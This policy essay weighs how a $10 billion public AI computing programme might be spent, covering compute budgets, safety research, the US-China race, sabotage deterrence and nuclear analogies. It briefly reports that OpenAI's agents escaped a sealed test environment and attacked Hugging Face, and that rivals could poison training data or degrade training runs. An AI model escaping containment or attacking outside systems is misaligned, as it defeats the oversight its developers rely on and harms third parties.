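At mid-2025 prices, $10 billion would buy about 178,000 H100e. In 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, a year's work on those chips comes to:

178,000 × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.2e27 FLOP

GPT-4's final training run took about 2.1e25 FLOP, so the machine could do roughly 106 runs of that size in a year. The table shows several ways to divide a year of the machine's computing power.

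| Use of the year | Compute per project | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| One run on the whole machine | 2.2e27 FLOP | 4 times Grok 4 |
| One final run with 10% of the total, experiments with the rest | 2.2e26 FLOP | Half of Grok 3 |
| 106 equal projects | 2.1e25 FLOP | GPT-4 |
| 500 equal projects | 4.4e24 FLOP | 1.3 times DeepSeek-V3 |
| 5,000 equal projects | 4.4e23 FLOP | The multi-token prediction experiments |

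A developer that used the whole year's computing power on one training run would have none left for the experiments that make a large run work. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final runs. The same share of the public machine's year would allow 2.2e26 FLOP, but OpenAI's tenth covered several models. GPT-4.5 alone took about 7 per cent of the budget, which would be 1.6e26 FLOP on the public machine. If the programme used 23 per cent of its computing power on final runs, as MiniMax did, it could match the training compute of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

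Under the more favourable assumptions of 2026 prices and 8-bit numbers, the same money buys 320,000 H100e, which would do about 8e27 FLOP in a year. A tenth of that is 8e26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 took but only about half of GPT-6 Astra's run, if that run lasted three months.

Hundreds of smaller projects could each do substantial research on the same machine. If it were split into 500 equal shares, each group would have about 356 H100e for a year, worth about $6 million at $2 per H100e-hour. One share is about three times the compute used for all 36 published methods on Barnett's list. Many small jobs would probably run at lower utilisation than a single large job, but even at 20 per cent each group could repeat DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study about 20 times.

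With equal shares, none of the 500 groups could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly nine times as much computing power as each would get. An uneven split would allow a wider range of training runs. Half of the year's computing time could go to 500 groups with 2.2e24 FLOP each, a quarter to 26 runs the size of GPT-4's, and the last quarter to one run slightly larger than Grok 4's. The large run would need the whole machine for three months, so everyone else would have to wait.

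### One frontier model

The best argument for a single public model is that outside researchers could study every stage of its training. EleutherAI published what outsiders need to do this for its small Pythia models, but few companies do the same for large ones. A public run of 2.2e26 FLOP would use about six times as much compute as the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

A government might also want a model that no foreign company can withdraw. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, lists national control over AI among the aims that a dedicated public AI machine can serve.

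The model would soon be outdated, though, and the experiments needed to develop it would take up nine-tenths of the machine. The Institute for Progress doubts that the US Department of Energy should compete on computing power, because companies spend so much more. It suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator that takes on early risks. It says a new public model needs a specific justification, such as open weights, the chance to train scientists, or knowledge that only the national laboratories have.

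### A shared facility

A shared facility can support several ideas at once, and it reaches people for whom a little computing power makes a large difference. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States. Interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small groups of chips for development work, not a giant cluster. The transformer paper is further evidence that a small group can be enough for research, since it used eight chips.

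But a facility that gave all its users equal small shares could not test which of their methods still work at frontier scale.

Users also need help, and Davies and Vipra found shortages of people who can connect large numbers of chips and make software run well on them. Choosing the hardware is risky too, because governments must buy it without reliable forecasts of demand. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer contains only ordinary processors, which suit simulation but not AI, and some of their interviewees now regard it as the wrong choice.

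### Work that companies underfund

Companies have weaker reasons to pay for safety research, independent evaluation and replication than for better products. A public programme could make a large difference in these areas with a small share of its machine. By a very rough estimate, Anthropic's safety work used $350 million of compute in the first half of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, that is about 40,000 H100s running continuously, or a little under a quarter of the public machine.

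The programme could easily run some of the experiments that universities cannot afford. For example, it would take two training runs to test whether filtering dangerous text out of the training data still works for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and these would use 4 per cent of the machine's capacity for a year.

Replication could take much more. To find out which of Barnett's 36 methods help at GPT-4's size, a laboratory could train a baseline model with none of them and 36 models with one method each. This is a simplification, since some methods only work together and a few just make the same arithmetic faster. The 37 runs would take 35 per cent of the year's computing power. Repeating each run three times, to separate real effects from chance, would take slightly more than the whole year's. No university could attempt this, and a company has little reason to publish the results.

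Evaluating a finished model takes little compute. A public evaluator mainly needs permission to examine the companies' closed models, so the programme would need agreements with those companies or legal powers, as well as computing power.

### Directing chips that companies already own

The government's fourth option is to use its authority to direct the companies' chips instead of supplying its own. The five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so adding the $10 billion machine would increase that total by only 3 per cent.

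The strongest argument for putting the companies' chips under one organisation combines speed with security. The chips are already running, and a single organisation could end the duplication that occurs when five companies test similar ideas in secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier companies as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and says that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but the companies' models would be valuable to a foreign government.

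The government could direct companies' computing power to public research without requiring a single giant training run. A rule that reserved 3 per cent of the five companies' chips for public research would provide as much computing power as the $10 billion machine, with no construction. Compensating the companies at $1.50 to $2.00 per H100e-hour would cost $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion a year, so after about four years the government would have spent as much as it would on its own machine.

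A voluntary version already exists in the Genesis Mission's consortium, whose members get access to government data and facilities in return for contributions. According to the Institute for Progress, at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed memorandums with the Department of Energy. The companies decide how much to give, so the department cannot plan a large experiment around their contributions.

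### The case from competition

The political argument for a single national project is about China. The USCC's 2024 report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The USCC wanted the United States to build artificial general intelligence that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

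If a system like that gave its first owner a lasting advantage, coming second would be very damaging. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* reproduces his remark.

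Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* objects that the recommendation reads as if it had been inserted into the report, because its phrasing is unlike the rest. This is a fair reason not to treat the recommendation as a worked-out plan, but it doesn't address the argument for it. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* says the commission's 2025 report kept its recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission publicly applied the same reasoning to quantum technology.

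How much being first matters depends on how AI creates power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI increases gradually. A country with a slightly weaker model still gets most of the benefit, so a lead of a year or two in AI is worth less than a similar lead in nuclear weapons would have been.

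*Two Loops* (2026), a paper by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China gains an advantage by using AI throughout its factories, which produces industrial data for building better systems. A larger American training run would not prevent this, and limits on China's training compute might not either, because open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI this way.

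### Whether a national project would provoke rivals

The best-known warning against such a project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. It argues that the project would set off the conflict it was supposed to win, though it does not dismiss the competition with China.

The argument starts with what China would see. The US government would use the Defense Production Act to send chips to a remote compound that satellites could easily observe. The compound's stated purpose would be to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Whichever outcome it expected, China would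 have a reason to stop the project before it finished.

A rival could sabotage the project in many ways. Its spies could identify targets, insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

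They also think defending the site is impractical. Building underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the site. A project with a budget like Berg and Ho's $732 billion might be able to pay for this, but the delay would be too long, since its advantage would last two years at most.

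Hendrycks later told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that neither country can count on a substantial lead over the other, so a plan that depends on racing ahead is not very robust.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion while accepting the two assumptions that advocates of a race need. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. An adversary that understands the stakes has reason to attack. Racing would be safe only if the adversary did not understand them, the project stayed secret, or the adversary thought it could win, and each of these is either implausible or defeats the point of racing. A system able to overpower a nuclear state would also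 be a mortal threat if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below illustrate the difference. Higher scores mark outcomes a country prefers.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
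| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better when p is below one half. A treaty with inspections could therefore work by convincing each side that the other is probably not racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score highest, say 4, so racing would be better whatever the value of p.

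The dispute is partly over that one number. People who expect a victorious America to lose control of its AI system or lose its democracy give racing alone a lower score than people who think it would be safe. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That would be hard if the project used the companies' existing data centres, where the same chips serve ordinary customers.

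Deterrence by sabotage has a similar weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it works only if countries can see their rivals' progress. A government that underestimated a rival's progress would act too late, and one that overestimated it might attack unnecessarily. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory and relies on stabilising measures to make it work. The original proposal includes openness about data centres and agreement on how each side would escalate.

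The warning applies to private projects too. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival would have as much reason to fear a superintelligence owned by OpenAI as one owned by a government. A government programme can add an official declaration of intent and a larger concentration of chips. A shared research machine with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity would add neither, so among public programmes the warning applies mainly to those that pool the companies' chips or spend at the scale of the Manhattan Project.

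### The trouble with the nuclear analogy

Gibbons criticises the comparison with nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies decide alone when to release powerful models, and they answer to investors.

Nuclear-armed states also work hard to keep control of their weapons, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. To show how hard AI is to contain, Gibbons cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She wants rules that bind every developer, stricter test environments and, if necessary, delayed releases.

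These points do not count against public control. If unelected executives have too much power over AI, a government project is one possible remedy, and a laboratory with no customers could keep its models private. But OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before release, and a public laboratory would run the same risk. It would also face pressure to hurry if the government had declared a race.

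Tooze argues that the analogy makes the present danger look cleaner than it is. It suggests a state running a solemn wartime effort, but AI grew out of the commercial technology behind search engines and advertising.

The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum essay on the atomic scientists, concludes that finding out whether a race exists before joining it is worth a lot, and that experts should be wary when officials insist on secrecy.

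Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a race for superintelligence, in which they fear officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control.

Others defend the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history and finds that this history can inform AI policy even though the technologies differ. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks Cold War strategy has useful lessons, especially the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

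An article in The National Interest (2025) attributes the Manhattan Project's success after three years to decades of basic science and open exchange among allies, especially with Britain. On this reading, a government that wanted to repeat that success would fund basic research generously, which is closer to running a shared facility than to building one secret model. The Institute for Progress draws another lesson for the Genesis Mission, which had 26 official challenges at the time, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal.

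### Who gets access

Every design except a single government laboratory needs rules about who may use the machine. Davies and Vipra found that programmes select users by nationality, size, legal status, scientific merit or the likely value of their work. EuroHPC reserves half of its computing time for researchers across the EU and lets member states allocate the rest. Saudi Arabia requires start-ups to register in the country.

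Computing time on public machines often goes to people other than those the government intended. Academics remain the main users of many of these machines, and groups that already know how to apply have an advantage. Publicising a programme does little to change this. Davies and Vipra recommend training, technical help and small trial grants, so that newcomers can find out what a project needs before asking for a large allocation.

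Access can also come with conditions, most commonly that users publish their results openly or release what they make under particular licences. Governments seldom ask for a share of profits or equity, partly because most of the work is basic research. Not asking for a share would matter more on a $10 billion machine. A start-up with one of the 500 equal shares would receive computing time worth about $6 million a year, and if its product succeeded, its investors would keep the gains even though the public had paid for much of the development. But strict conditions could drive away users with other options. Davies and Vipra suggest requiring users to share findings and trained models while allowing them to build commercial products.

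They also recommend that independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies allocate the computing time. Officials who run a programme should have to wait before taking jobs with the companies it deals with.

### Whether the money goes to the same suppliers

Most of the budget would go to chip makers, whoever uses the machine. About $8 billion of the $10 billion would pay for hardware. If Nvidia received all $8 billion, about $5.8 billion would be gross profit at its current margin. The actual figure would be lower because server makers and other suppliers would take a share, but a programme meant to reduce dependence on a few large companies could still enrich one of them.

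Vouchers for private cloud services spare the government from choosing and maintaining hardware, but the money goes to existing providers. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that such schemes can amount to subsidising deals between large domestic companies and large foreign suppliers.

Buying hardware only for AI weakens a government's position, because few companies can supply it. Governments also depend on hardware companies to teach their staff the software that runs the chips. Nvidia's chips need CUDA, the company's own programming system, so the more code users write for it, the harder it becomes to switch to other chips. Davies and Vipra judge that building a domestic chip industry is close to impossible for most countries in the near future.

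A programme could reserve some capacity to test hardware from smaller firms, as Davies and Vipra suggest. On the $10 billion machine, 5 per cent of the hardware budget would be $400 million, which would matter far more to a small chip maker than to Nvidia. But this would make the machine more complex to use, since different makes of chip are hard to combine in one job and users would need to adapt their software.

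The Department of Energy has chosen chips from both AMD and Nvidia for its new machines, but AMD is also a main user of Lux, the machine it supplies, with half of the computing time.

Even a $10 billion buyer would have little power over Nvidia. Davies and Vipra recommend using competition law alongside public purchasing, for example by requiring dominant companies to give fair access to systems such as CUDA.
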